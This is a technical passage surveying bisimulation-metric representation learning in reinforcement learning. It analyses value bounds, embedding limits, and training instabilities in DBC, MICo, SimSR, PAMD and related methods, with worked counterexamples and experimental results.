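The factor $1/(1-c_T)$ suggests a remedy: choose $c_T$ below $\gamma$, so that the metric looks less far ahead and model errors have less time to accumulate. The metric then misses differences in distant rewards. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong calculate the cost by treating such a metric as one for the same process with discount factor $c_T$. With rewards between 0 and 1, lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $c_T$ changes any value by at most

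$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-c_T} = \frac{\gamma - c_T}{(1-\gamma)(1-c_T)}.$$

Their Theorem 1 adds twice this amount to the bound on the difference between two states' values, once for each state. Their bounds for merged states add the same penalty, once for the true value and once for the merged value, and $1-c_T$ replaces $1-\gamma$ in the denominators. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_R = 1$ this gives:

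| $c_T$ | Penalty | Coefficient on $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ | Coefficient on $\mathcal{E}_r$ | Coefficient on $\mathcal{E}_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 20,000 | 19,800 |
| 0.985 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 8,889 | 8,756 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 10 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

At $c_T = 0.9$, the coefficients on the model errors are about a hundred times smaller, but the penalty alone exceeds the largest possible value.

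No intermediate choice of $c_T$ gives a useful bound where $c_T = \gamma$ fails. Let $H = 1/(1-c_T)$ be the metric's horizon. If only the reward error is present, the bound is $2H^2\mathcal{E}_r + 2(100 - H)$. Reducing $H$ from 100 lowers this bound only if $\mathcal{E}_r$ is above 0.005, and for errors that large the bound is at least 100 even at the best $H$. The other error terms lead to essentially the same conclusion.

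The penalty can be halved. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lower discount factor reduces both the true value and the merged value, each by at most $100 - H$, so the two reductions differ by at most $100 - H$. With this correction, a shorter horizon starts to help at $\mathcal{E}_r = 0.0025$, where the bound is 50, the same error bound as guessing a value of 50 for every state.

A shorter horizon can still help in practice. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC performed much better on a sparse-reward pole-balancing task with $c_R = c_T = 0.5$ than with the usual weights. They link large values of $c_T$ to large and highly variable latent distances, which can destabilise training. They also speculate that the latent space may hold information about both horizons, because the critic still learns with the full discount factor. The value bound cannot explain the improvement, since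 it is at least 196 at $c_T = 0.5$, or 98 with the corrected penalty.

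## Whether a latent space can represent the metric at all

The metric-learning error compares latent distances with bisimulation distances. Training can bring it to zero only if some arrangement of latent points has the right distances. Luo and colleagues call an encoder an isometric embedding if

$$d(s,t) = \bar d\big(\phi(s),\phi(t)\big) \quad\text{for all states } s, t,$$

where $d$ is the behavioural distance that the encoder should reproduce and $\bar d$ is the distance used in the latent space. DBC and its successors all aim for such an encoder. They also rely on it during training, because they measure how far apart next states are in the latent space. Luo and colleagues prove that this gives the right transition distances if the embedding is isometric.

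For many processes no isometric embedding exists. The error then has a floor that neither more data nor a larger network can remove.

### Any finite metric can be a bisimulation metric

Take any metric $D$ on a finite set of states, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. Give the process one action per state, let every state lead only to itself, and let state $i$ pay a reward of $D(i,j)$ for action $j$. With weights $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$, the fixed-point equation is

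$$d(i,k) = \max_j\Big((1-\gamma)\,|D(i,j) - D(k,j)| + \gamma\, d(i,k)\Big).$$

The difference in rewards is at most $D(i,k)$ by the triangle inequality, and action $k$ attains this bound because $D(k,k) = 0$. So $d(i,k) = (1-\gamma)D(i,k) + \gamma\, d(i,k)$, which gives $d = D$. Bisimulation metrics therefore have no special structure that would make them easier to embed than other finite metrics.

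The same construction always gives an isometric embedding if each state's latent point is its list of rewards and the latent distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. But this embedding needs up to one coordinate per state, so it may not compress the representation.

### The floor for Euclidean and L1 distances

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that a 1935 result by Schoenberg implies that many finite metrics do not fit into a Euclidean space of any dimension. For example, no Euclidean space contains four points where a centre is at distance 1 from three leaves and the leaves are at distance 2 from each other.

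Suppose a Euclidean embedding gets every distance right to within $\varepsilon$. Put the centre at the origin and the leaves at $u_1, u_2, u_3$. Then

$$\sum_{i<j}\|u_i-u_j\|^2 = 3\sum_i\|u_i\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 \le 3\sum_i\|u_i\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is at least $3(2-\varepsilon)^2$ and the right-hand side is at most $9(1+\varepsilon)^2$, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2-\sqrt3}{1+\sqrt3} \approx 0.098.$$

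Placing the centre point in the middle of an equilateral triangle formed by the other three points attains this error, which is 4.9 percent of the largest distance. Adding dimensions does not reduce it.

Very simple processes have distances like these. Suppose three states form a cycle in which one state gives a reward of 1 and the other two give none. A fourth state gives no reward and leads only to itself. There is a single action, so the on-policy and all-actions metrics agree. With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma = 0.99$, each state in the cycle is about 33.3 from the fourth state. Any two states in the cycle are about 66.7 apart, because trajectories starting from them never receive the reward at the same step. Any Euclidean encoder gets at least one of these distances wrong by at least 3.27. In the bound of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, an encoder error of that size contributes 327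 to the value error, although no value exceeds 100. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the contribution is about 3.2, and values lie between 0 and 10.

The floor makes the guarantee useless, but it does not make the agent perform badly. A network could easily store the values of these four states, so the encoder may be adequate.

The four points do fit into a space with the $L_1$ distance, which DBC's paper uses. Put the centre at the origin and the leaves at distance 1 along three different axes. More generally, if the policy and the transitions are deterministic, the on-policy metric is

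$$d_\pi(s,t) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\,|r_n(s) - r_n(t)|,$$

where $r_n(s)$ is the reward $n$ steps after $s$. This is the $L_1$ distance between two lists of discounted rewards, so an $L_1$ latent space with enough dimensions has no floor. Fifty dimensions may not be enough. If the coordinates are the first 50 discounted rewards, the embedding can miss up to 60.5 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, although a better choice of coordinates may exist for a given process.

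The all-actions metric cannot always be represented exactly by $L_1$ distances. Suppose there is a group of two states and a group of three, with distance 1 between states in different groups and distance 2 between states in the same group. These are the path lengths in the graph $K_{2,3}$. The four distances within groups add up to 8, and the six distances between groups add up to 6. In an $L_1$ space, the total within groups can't exceed the total between groups. An $L_1$ distance counts the thresholds on each axis that separate two points, and a threshold with $i$ of the three states and $j$ of the two on its left separates $(i-j)(i-j-1)$ more pairs between groups than within them. This number is never negative, because $i-j$ is an integer.

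If each distance can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the inequality becomes $8 - 4\varepsilon \le 6 + 6\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.2, or 10 percent of the largest distance. By the construction above, a process with five states and five actions has this metric. An error of half a percent already makes DBC's value bound vacuous at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### MICo: drawing the next states independently

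There are two ways around the floor: train the encoder towards a different behavioural distance, or change how distance is measured in the latent space. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, changed both. Their distance, whose name stands for "matching under independent couplings", replaces the cheapest transport plan with one that draws the two next states independently:

$$U(s,t) = |r^\pi_s - r^\pi_t| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\pi_s,\; t'\sim P^\pi_t}\big[U(s',t')\big].$$

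The expected distance between independently drawn next states is at least the minimum over all transport plans, so $U \ge d_\pi$ and $U$ still bounds the difference in $V^\pi$. $U$ is also much easier to learn, because an average over sampled next states gives an unbiased estimate of its second term. If rewards depend only on the state, a standard sampling algorithm converges to $U$. When the transition probabilities are known, the computation for $U$ grows as $|S|^4$, compared with $|S|^5|A|$ in practice for the all-actions metric.

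But $U$ no longer assigns distance zero to every pair of states that behave identically. In the four-state process from the background section, let $s$ and $t$ both reach the rewarding state $v$ with probability 0.5 and the worthless state $u$ otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $u$ and $v$ are 10 apart, and two independent draws of the next state differ half the time. So $U(s,t) = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$, although $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar. The same calculation gives $U(s,s) = 4.5$.

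Ordinary latent distances cannot represent this, since a point is always at distance zero from itself. MICo therefore uses

$$U_\phi(s,t) = \tfrac12\big(\|\phi(s)\|^2 + \|\phi(t)\|^2\big) + \beta\,\theta\big(\phi(s),\phi(t)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\beta = 0.1$. The squared lengths represent the self-distances, and the angle represents the rest.

This form also has a minimum error. Two states that lead only to themselves, with rewards of 1 and 0 at $\gamma = 0.99$, should be 100 apart and have self-distances of zero. But the angle term is at most $0.1\pi \approx 0.31$, so almost all of the 100 has to come from the lengths, which also set the self-distances. So at least one of the three distances is wrong by 49.8 or more.

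### The kernel view

Subtracting the self-distances gives what Castro and colleagues call the reduced MICo distance:

$$\Pi U(s,t) = U(s,t) - \tfrac12 U(s,s) - \tfrac12 U(t,t).$$

The reduced distance is zero for the identical states above, but it does not bound the difference in value. Castro and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a two-state process in which the values differ by 1.82 and the reduced distance is 1.29.

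The reduced distance can understate the difference in values far more than that. If $s$ and $t$ reach $v$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their values differ by $9|p-q|$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, but their reduced distance is $9(p-q)^2$. For $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.52$, the values differ by 0.18 and the reduced distance is 0.0036. Multiplying the distance by a constant does not help, because the ratio of the value difference to the distance is $1/|p-q|$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches $q$. The reduced distance also violates the triangle inequality. For three states that reach $v$ with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the distance from the first to the second and from the second to the third is 0.09 each, but the distance from the first to the third is 0.36.

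The 2023 paper explains where the square comes from. It measures how similar two states are, rather than how different, with a kernel $k$. For rewards between $-1$ and 1,

$$k(s,t) = 1 - \tfrac12|r^\pi_s - r^\pi_t| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(s',t')\big],$$

with the next states again drawn independently. A kernel is an inner product between points in some space, and the squared distance between two of these points is exactly $\Pi U$. So the reduced MICo distance always has an exact embedding with at most one dimension per state, provided that the latent distance is the squared Euclidean one. The centre and three leaves illustrate the difference. With the centre at the origin and the leaves at length 1 along three perpendicular axes, the squared distances are exactly 1 and 2.

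Fewer dimensions suffice if some error is acceptable. According to Castro and colleagues, $8\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of states, counting states at distance zero from each other as one. For a million states and an error of 10 percent, that is about 11,000 dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the guarantee covers at most 518 states, even if the error is allowed to approach 100 percent. Particular processes may need far fewer dimensions than the guarantee requires.

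The 2023 paper also states that $\Pi U$ bounds the difference in value once we add a term for randomness in the next reward. This term is at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the next state's reward. The bound is false as stated. We get a counterexample by inserting an unrewarded step, so that $s$ and $t$ each lead to one of two intermediate states, one of which leads to $v$ and the other to $u$. The next reward is then never random, so the added term is zero. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 at $\gamma = 0.9$, the values differ by 0.162, but the reduced distance is 0.0032. The proof adds back only differences in the next reward, but the subtracted self-distances also include differences in all later rewards.

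A bound without any added term does hold for the square root. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $F_n$ and $G_n$ be the cumulative distributions of the reward $r^\pi$ at the states reached $n$ steps after $s$ and $t$. Unrolling the definition gives

$$\Pi U(s,t) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n \int_0^1 \big(F_n(z) - G_n(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

The expected rewards at step $n$ differ by at most the square root of the $n$-th integral. Adding these differences over all steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

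$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\Pi U(s,t)}{1-\gamma}}.$$

For 0.50 and 0.52 in the original four-state process, the bound is 0.19 and the true gap is 0.18. Since $\sqrt{\Pi U}$ is the Euclidean distance between the two latent points, the value changes by at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ per unit of latent distance, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. However, small errors in the reduced distance matter more than small errors in $d_\pi$. If two states have the same encoding but their true reduced distance is 1, out of a possible 100, their values can differ by 10, whereas an error of 1 in $d_\pi$ would allow a difference of only 1.

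In practice, training fits the encoder's inner products $\phi(s)\cdot\phi(t)$, rather than distances, to the right-hand side of the kernel equation. Castro and colleagues computed the distances and values exactly for about 17,000 small random processes. On average, the reduced distance was closer to the true difference in value than either $U$ or $d_\pi$, although it sometimes underestimated it.

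### SimSR and RAP

Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, kept MICo's equation but scaled every latent vector to length 1 and measured the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This is half the squared Euclidean distance, so SimSR has the geometry of the kernel view restricted to a sphere. This distance is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. Two successive 60-degree turns in the same direction each have a distance of 0.5, but the combined 120-degree turn has a distance of 1.5.

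Zang and colleagues state that their operator has the same fixed point as MICo's. This is true, but if that fixed point has positive self-distances, no encoder can represent it, because the cosine distance from a point to itself is always zero. If the equation holds for every pair of different states, with self-distances set to zero, the latent distance still bounds the difference in value, because identical next states have the same value.

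The larger problem is that a cosine distance is at most 2, while rewards between 0 and 1 can produce distances of up to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For two states that lead only to themselves, with rewards of 1 and 0, the training target is $1 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.98$ when the latent points are as far apart as possible, which is still above the maximum of 2. Rewards would need a range of only 0.02 for the cosine distance to represent every distance. Zang and colleagues see the fixed scale as an advantage because it stops large rewards from dominating the representation, but it also prevents latent distances from being used as bounds on value without rescaling.

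Chen and Pan, in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examine the gap between the exact metric and the easier distance that replaces it, and separately the gap between that distance and what the encoder learns. Their RAP distance is the method mentioned earlier that corrects for random rewards. If two states each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average squared difference between sampled rewards is 0.5. The two variances also add up to 0.5, so subtracting them leaves the correct difference of zero.

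According to Luo and colleagues, RAP's implementation combines this correction with the 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussian predictions and an angular latent distance. If the rewards and transitions were exact, the reward and transition terms would still bound the difference in value, as in other metrics based on $W_2$. RAP keeps DBC's assumption that the next latent point is Gaussian, an assumption MICo avoids.

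### Comparing state-action pairs

A different revision treats the randomness in rewards as information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that $d_\pi$ compares only average rewards, so it can be zero for two states in which the policy acts differently. They define a distance $G$ between state-action pairs and average it over the policy's actions to get a distance between states:

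$$G\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) = |R(s,a) - R(t,b)| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',t')\big], \qquad U(s,t) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s),\; b\sim\pi(t)}\big[G\big((s,a),(t,b)\big)\big].$$

They prove that $U$ bounds differences in $V^\pi$ and that $G$ bounds differences in the action values $Q^\pi$.

The state distance separates more states than $d_\pi$, including some that behave identically. In the previous section's example of random rewards, DBC's updates settle at a distance of 50 although $d_\pi$ is zero. Under the new definition, 50 is the correct distance, and each state is also at distance 50 from itself.

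The distance $G$ is a clearer improvement. The earlier states $x$ and $y$ have opposite optimal actions, but $d_{\pi^*}$ places them at distance zero. The new state distance between them is also zero under the optimal policy, but action $a$ gives reward 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, so $G\big((x,a),(y,a)\big) = 1$. The method encodes a state-action pair by combining $\phi(s)$ with the action, so $\phi$ must encode $x$ and $y$ differently to represent this distance, provided the data include action $a$ in both states.

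The training method departs from the definition in two ways. It fits $G$ but takes $U$ directly from the distance between state encodings, with no loss that makes $U$ the average of $G$. It also replaces the weights 1 and $\gamma$ with $1-c$ and $c$, and learns $c$. The usual proof of the value bound requires $c \ge \gamma$, but nothing enforces this. If $c$ approaches 1 and the encoder maps every state to the same point, the loss approaches zero because the reward term disappears. A low loss therefore cannot rule out this collapse, though training may never reach it.

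### PAMD: adapting the latent distance

Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, leave the target alone and learn the latent distance together with the encoder. For two latent points $z$ and $z'$, a small network produces a positive-definite matrix, and the distance is

$$\delta(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^\top\, \tilde G(z,z')\,(z-z')}.$$

The network takes both points as input, so the weights on the latent directions can differ from pair to pair. With 50 latent dimensions, it outputs 1,275 numbers, which fill a triangular matrix $L$. The method computes $LL^\top$, adds the same product computed with the two points swapped so that their order doesn't matter, and adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity. It then divides by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, to stop the network from meeting its targets by scaling up the matrix.

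Apart from a tiny constant added for numerical stability, Roh and colleagues prove that

$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,\|z-z'\| \le \delta(z,z') \le \|z-z'\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is about $\lambda$ divided by the trace. If $\delta$ equals a distance that bounds the difference in value, then by the upper inequality the value changes by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance. The lower inequality is weaker. In 50 dimensions $\alpha$ is at most 1/50, so the guarantee allows two states to be at least seven times as far apart in Euclidean distance as in $\delta$. The policy and the critic take the latent points as input, without the matrix.

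PAMD removes the Euclidean floor. If the three leaves are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides slightly longer than 2, and the centre is in the middle, about 1.15 from each, the matrix can shrink the distances to exactly 2 and 1. More generally, a suitable matrix for each pair can produce any set of positive distances, even ones that violate the triangle inequality, if there are at least two dimensions, the points are far enough apart and $\lambda$ is small enough. Roh and colleagues do not claim that $\delta$ satisfies the triangle inequality.

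With this much freedom, the distance network might fit the targets while the encoder learns nothing. Roh and colleagues tested this on stored data from a simulated walking task by freezing the encoder and training only the distance. An unconstrained network with almost the same number of parameters quickly reduced the loss, but PAMD's loss levelled off well above zero. When the encoder was also trained, PAMD reached about the same loss as the unconstrained network. PAMD's loss may have stayed high with the frozen encoder partly because $\delta$ can never exceed the Euclidean distance between the encoder's fixed outputs.

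Roh and colleagues report higher returns but do not measure the distortion, the gap between $\delta$ and the true behavioural distance. As with DBC, a low training loss does not show that this gap is small. Roh and colleagues note that theorems about the target distance still apply because the target is unchanged. But a value bound for the latent space also needs an upper bound on the metric-learning error, which PAMD does not have.

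### Fitting a small model with the exact metric

Another option is to minimise the bisimulation distance between the real process and a smaller model, instead of matching distances between latent points. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Markov chains, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. It builds on a 2024 result that the bisimulation metric is an optimal transport distance between whole processes. The transport plan pairs trajectories step by step, and neither process's steps may depend on the other's future.

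This distance is the solution of a linear program, and a 2025 algorithm estimates it from sampled transitions alone. The model's parameters affect the program only through the frequency of each transition in the model. At the optimum, computing the gradient requires differentiating only those frequencies, with the program's other variables held constant. The method alternates between solving the transport problem and adjusting the model. If the solver stops early, the gradient is biased.

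The transport plan also gives a soft encoder, which assigns each original state a probability distribution over the model's states. In one test, Calo and colleagues compressed a chain of 25 states, consisting of five groups of identical states, into a model with five states. The distance fell almost to zero and the encoder recovered the groups. With fewer than five model states the distance stayed large, and with more than five the extra states went unused. In another test, the method started with a guess of the wrong sign for the drift of a 16-state random walk and recovered the true drift, overshooting slightly.

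Memory and computation per step grow with the square of the number of original states times the square of the number of model states. Compressing 25 states into five requires a table of 15,625 entries, but fitting a 300-state model to a 300-state process requires 8.1 billion entries. Calo and colleagues put the current limit at a few hundred states. Larger problems would require replacing the tables with neural networks, which they expect to be difficult to train stably.

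## Learning the metric while the policy and model change

Each metric described so far is defined for one policy and one set of transition probabilities. Iteration finds such a metric because it applies the same operator every time, and each application shrinks the remaining error by the factor $c_T$. An agent in training keeps changing the operator. When it updates its policy, the metric it should learn changes. When it updates its encoder, the latent distances that make up the training target change, and so do the points the dynamics model should predict. The model may also predict points that are not the encoding of any state, where the metric is undefined.

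Zhang and colleagues train DBC's components in turn because they found a single combined loss less stable. The critic's targets come from a copy of the encoder that moves 0.5 percent of the way towards the current encoder at each update. The bisimulation loss instead uses the current encoder to compute both the latent distance and its target, so the target changes whenever the encoder does.

### DBC's convergence theorem

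The 2004 proof starts with all distances at zero and shows that no iteration decreases them. This guarantee fails when the policy changes, because the correct distances can then shrink. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves, and an early policy earns 1 per step in one and nothing in the other. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with weight 1 on the reward difference and $\gamma$ on the distance between next states, the two states are 100 apart. Once the policy learns to earn 1 per step in both, the distance is zero.

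Zhang and colleagues therefore prove their Theorem 1 in two stages. They assume that each new policy chooses the best action in every state according to the previous policy's exact values. By the policy improvement theorem, no state's value ever falls, and the policy settles on an optimal one. The policy is then fixed, so the distances converge to its metric by Castro's result for fixed policies. This argument works in a finite process if the agent breaks ties consistently, but it doesn't cover the distances while the policy is still improving.

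When actions are tied, two policies can have equal values but different metrics. In the earlier example of two observations with tied actions, the distance is either zero or 1.8, depending on how the policy breaks the tie. If an agent keeps switching between these two ways of breaking the tie, its values stay constant but its metric never converges.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong consider the assumption of continuous improvement too strong. The theorem needs an improving policy to produce a good metric, but DBC trains its policy by gradient steps on a non-convex objective, and that policy needs a good encoder to improve. They identify two ways this loop can fail, in which the latent space either collapses or explodes.

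### Collapse when rewards are nearly constant

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in expected reward between any two states under $\pi$, and let $D$ be the largest distance in $d_\pi$. Moving probability from one state to another never costs more than $D$ per unit, so every distance is at most $c_R\Delta + c_T D$. This includes the largest one, which gives

$$D \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\Delta.$$

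If the policy earns the same reward everywhere, all on-policy distances are zero, regardless of the dynamics. The all-actions metric avoids this problem because it also compares the rewards of actions that the policy never takes. In a task with sparse rewards, DBC's metric loss pushes all encodings together for as long as the replay buffer contains only zero rewards, even if the untrained policy has some chance of finding a reward, because DBC trains on sampled rewards.

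A collapsed metric can be correct for the current policy. If every state earns the same reward, every state has the same $V^\pi$, and merging them all causes no value error. But the collapse harms policy improvement, because an agent with only one latent point must use the same action probabilities in every state. If reaching the reward takes ten left turns and ten right turns, the agent's best policy is to turn left with probability 0.5 each time, which succeeds about once in a million attempts.

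Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also relate the average distance to the average difference in reward. Assume that transitions are deterministic, and draw two states independently from the distribution that the policy visits in the long run. Their successors then have the same distribution, so averaging the metric's equation over such pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_\pi(s,t)\big] = \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|r^\pi_s - r^\pi_t|\big].$$

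If one visited state in a thousand has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the average difference in reward is 0.002. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the average distance is 0.2, on a scale that runs to 100. In a pole-balancing test with $c_T = 0.5$, the ratio of the two averages settled at the predicted value during training. The ratio can be right even if many individual distances are wrong, so the test confirms only the overall scale of the latent space.

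They propose two additions to DBC to prevent collapse. One is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent gives itself for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly:

$$r_I = \min\Big(r_{\max},\; \frac{\eta_r}{2n}\,\big\|\hat z' - z'\big\|^2\Big),$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent point, $z'$ is the actual one, $n$ is the number of latent dimensions, and $\eta_r$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus creates differences in reward where the task has none and encourages exploration. It also changes as the model learns, which adds another moving part to the metric's target, although it should fade as predictions improve. The bonus cannot reverse a complete collapse. If every state has the same encoding, the model can predict the next point perfectly, and the bonus is zero.

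The other addition is inverse dynamics, in which a small network predicts the agent's action from the latent points before and after it, and the prediction error also trains the encoder. This works without any reward, because the network cannot predict the action if the encoder maps every state to the same point. The encoder can still discard a background video, because the agent's actions do not affect it. But inverse dynamics can also separate states whose distance under $d_\pi$ is zero. This adds to the encoder error in the four-term value bound, so inverse dynamics can weaken the guarantee even when it helps the agent learn.

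### Explosion when predictions leave the latent space

Replacing $\Delta$ with the full range of rewards in the same argument shows that no true bisimulation distance can exceed $c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-c_T)$. The argument requires every next state to be one of the states whose distances $D$ already covers. A learned dynamics model can violate this requirement by predicting points outside the set of encodings.

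Suppose the model always predicts next points that are $\kappa$ times as far apart as the current ones. For two states whose rewards differ by 1, each full update changes the latent distance $x$ to

$$x \leftarrow 1 + \gamma\kappa x.$$

If the latent distance starts at zero, this adds up to the same geometric series as the earlier bound on $K_V$, with $\kappa$ in place of $K_P$, so the distance grows without limit if $\gamma\kappa$ is above 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a stretch of 2 percent is enough, and the latent distance passes 100, the largest possible true distance, after about 70 updates. Real training takes smaller steps and also corrects the model, but the encodings the model has to learn are moving outwards at the same time.

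The uniqueness result of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong for learned models requires predictions to stay in a closed subset of a compact state space, and the learned model's metric then obeys the same limit on distances as the true one. To enforce this in the latent space, they restrict both encodings and predictions to a ball:

$$\|z\| \le \frac{c_R\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{2(1-c_T)}.$$

The agent projects any vector longer than the ball's radius back onto the ball's surface. With rewards between 0 and 1, $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.99$, the radius is 50, so no two points in the ball can be more than 100 apart.

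The ball contains many points that encode no state, so strictly the theorem applies only if each of those points also has a reward and a next-point distribution. The constraint stops distances from growing past the limit, but it does not correct a model that stretches them. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong sometimes saw all the encodings settle close to the maximum length, and they suggest that other forms of normalization may work better.

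The DBC paper uses a related safeguard for images, passing each of the encoder's 50 outputs through a tanh function to keep it between $-1$ and 1. The largest possible $L_1$ distance is therefore 100, which happens to equal the limit for rewards between 0 and 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong describe the released image encoder as ending in layer normalization instead, which rescales the output vector. They demonstrate the explosion on a task without images.

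### Testing the remedies

For that task, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong made Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, much harder to learn. The standard version gives a reward as long as the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical. In training they gave it only within 0.12 degrees, but evaluated the agents on the standard version. They also added random noise to the observation, with up to three noise variables for every real one. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared DBC and its variants with soft actor-critic alone, the algorithm DBC builds on.

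Without noise, soft actor-critic solved the task, while DBC's latent space exploded and its performance broke down. Adding only the norm constraint made DBC perform as well as soft actor-critic. With two noise variables for every real one, soft actor-critic failed, but DBC with the norm constraint and intrinsic rewards still solved the task. With three, only the versions with both the norm constraint and intrinsic rewards succeeded, and adding inverse dynamics made them slightly more stable. The norm constraint alone still did much better than any method without it.

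Mountain Car separates the effects of the remedies more clearly. A weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, with a small penalty at every step and a large reward only at the top. Again with ten seeds, scores stayed close to zero for every method without intrinsic rewards. Intrinsic rewards alone were not enough, because DBC remained unstable. Adding the norm constraint solved the task, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier. At the highest noise level all methods struggled, and the combination of all three remedies did best.

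On a sparse version of Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, the constrained method and plain DBC performed about equally well. Both beat soft actor-critic when there was a lot of noise.

They also tested the method with five seeds on two DeepMind Control Suite tasks from camera images, a running cheetah and a pole swing-up with sparse rewards. Each task had one version with a plain background and one with natural video. The method clearly beat DBC in all four cases. It was competitive with soft actor-critic on plain backgrounds and learned slightly faster with video. DBC made no progress on the sparse task with video.

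For these comparisons, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong chose the weights on intrinsic rewards and inverse dynamics by trial, because they had no principled way to set them. Both weights ranged from 0.1 to 20 across tasks. The experiments show that controlling the scale of the latent space can rescue training. They measured returns and the size of the latent space, but not the gap between latent distances and the true metric, so they do not establish whether the encoder learns the right distances.

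### How far the metric moves with the policy

Kemertas and Jepson drop the assumption that the policy keeps improving and instead limit how much the metric can change when the policy does. Suppose that in every state the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ by at most $x$ in total variation. We can treat $\pi'$ as an imperfect model of $\pi$. With rewards between 0 and 1, its reward error is at most $x$. Its transition error is at most $x$ times the largest possible distance, $c_R/(1-c_T)$. The earlier formula for the effect of model errors on the metric then gives

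$$\|d_\pi - d_{\pi'}\|_\infty \le \frac{2c_R}{1-c_T}\Big(x + \frac{c_T\,x}{1-c_T}\Big) = \frac{2c_R\,x}{(1-c_T)^2}.$$

With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.99$, the bound is $20{,}000\,x$, so it exceeds the largest possible distance once half a percent of the action probability changes in every state. For metrics based on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which DBC uses, $\sqrt{x}$ replaces $x$, and a change of 0.0025 percent is enough.

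The metric really can be this sensitive. Suppose one action in a state pays 1 and stays there, while another pays nothing and leads to a state without any further reward. If the policy always stays, the two states are 100 apart at $\gamma = 0.99$. If it takes the other action with probability 0.01, their distance is

$$\frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 49.7.$$

A change of one percentage point in the policy has halved the distance.

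This suggests updating the policy in small steps. Kemertas and Jepson modify their policy-iteration procedure accordingly. The agent starts from its previous distances instead of from zero, applies the metric's operator $n$ times, and after finding an improved policy $\pi_g$ moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_k + \alpha\,\pi_g.$$

With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma$, each policy update moves the metric by at most $m = 2\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the distances were off by $e$ before the update, they are off by at most $e + m$ after it, and $n$ iterations reduce this to $\gamma^n(e+m)$. Over many rounds the error therefore settles at or below

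$$e = \frac{\gamma^n\, m}{1-\gamma^n},$$

and the policy loss is eventually at most

$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma\,(2\varepsilon + e)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again the cluster radius and $\delta$ the shortfall of the improvement step. Kemertas and Jepson's theorem has the same form but stricter conditions. It requires at least 28 iterations per round at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 527 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With exactly 28 iterations at $\gamma = 0.9$, it limits $\alpha$ to 0.00028. The calculation above needs neither condition.

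At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if $e$ is below 0.00005, even with perfect improvement steps and no merging. With 1,000 iterations per round, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00006 to meet this condition, and with $\alpha$ that small, halving the policy loss could take over a million rounds. With one iteration per round, $\alpha$ would have to be below $3 \times 10^{-11}$. DBC does less than one full iteration between policy updates, since it takes a single gradient step on a batch of pairs.

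The result also assumes that the agent applies the operator to every pair of states using the true rewards and transition probabilities, although errors in the metric can be added to $\varepsilon$. Mixing the two policies exactly is easy with a table of probabilities, but Kemertas and Jepson point out that it is difficult with neural policies over continuous actions. They therefore tested the procedure only on small processes.

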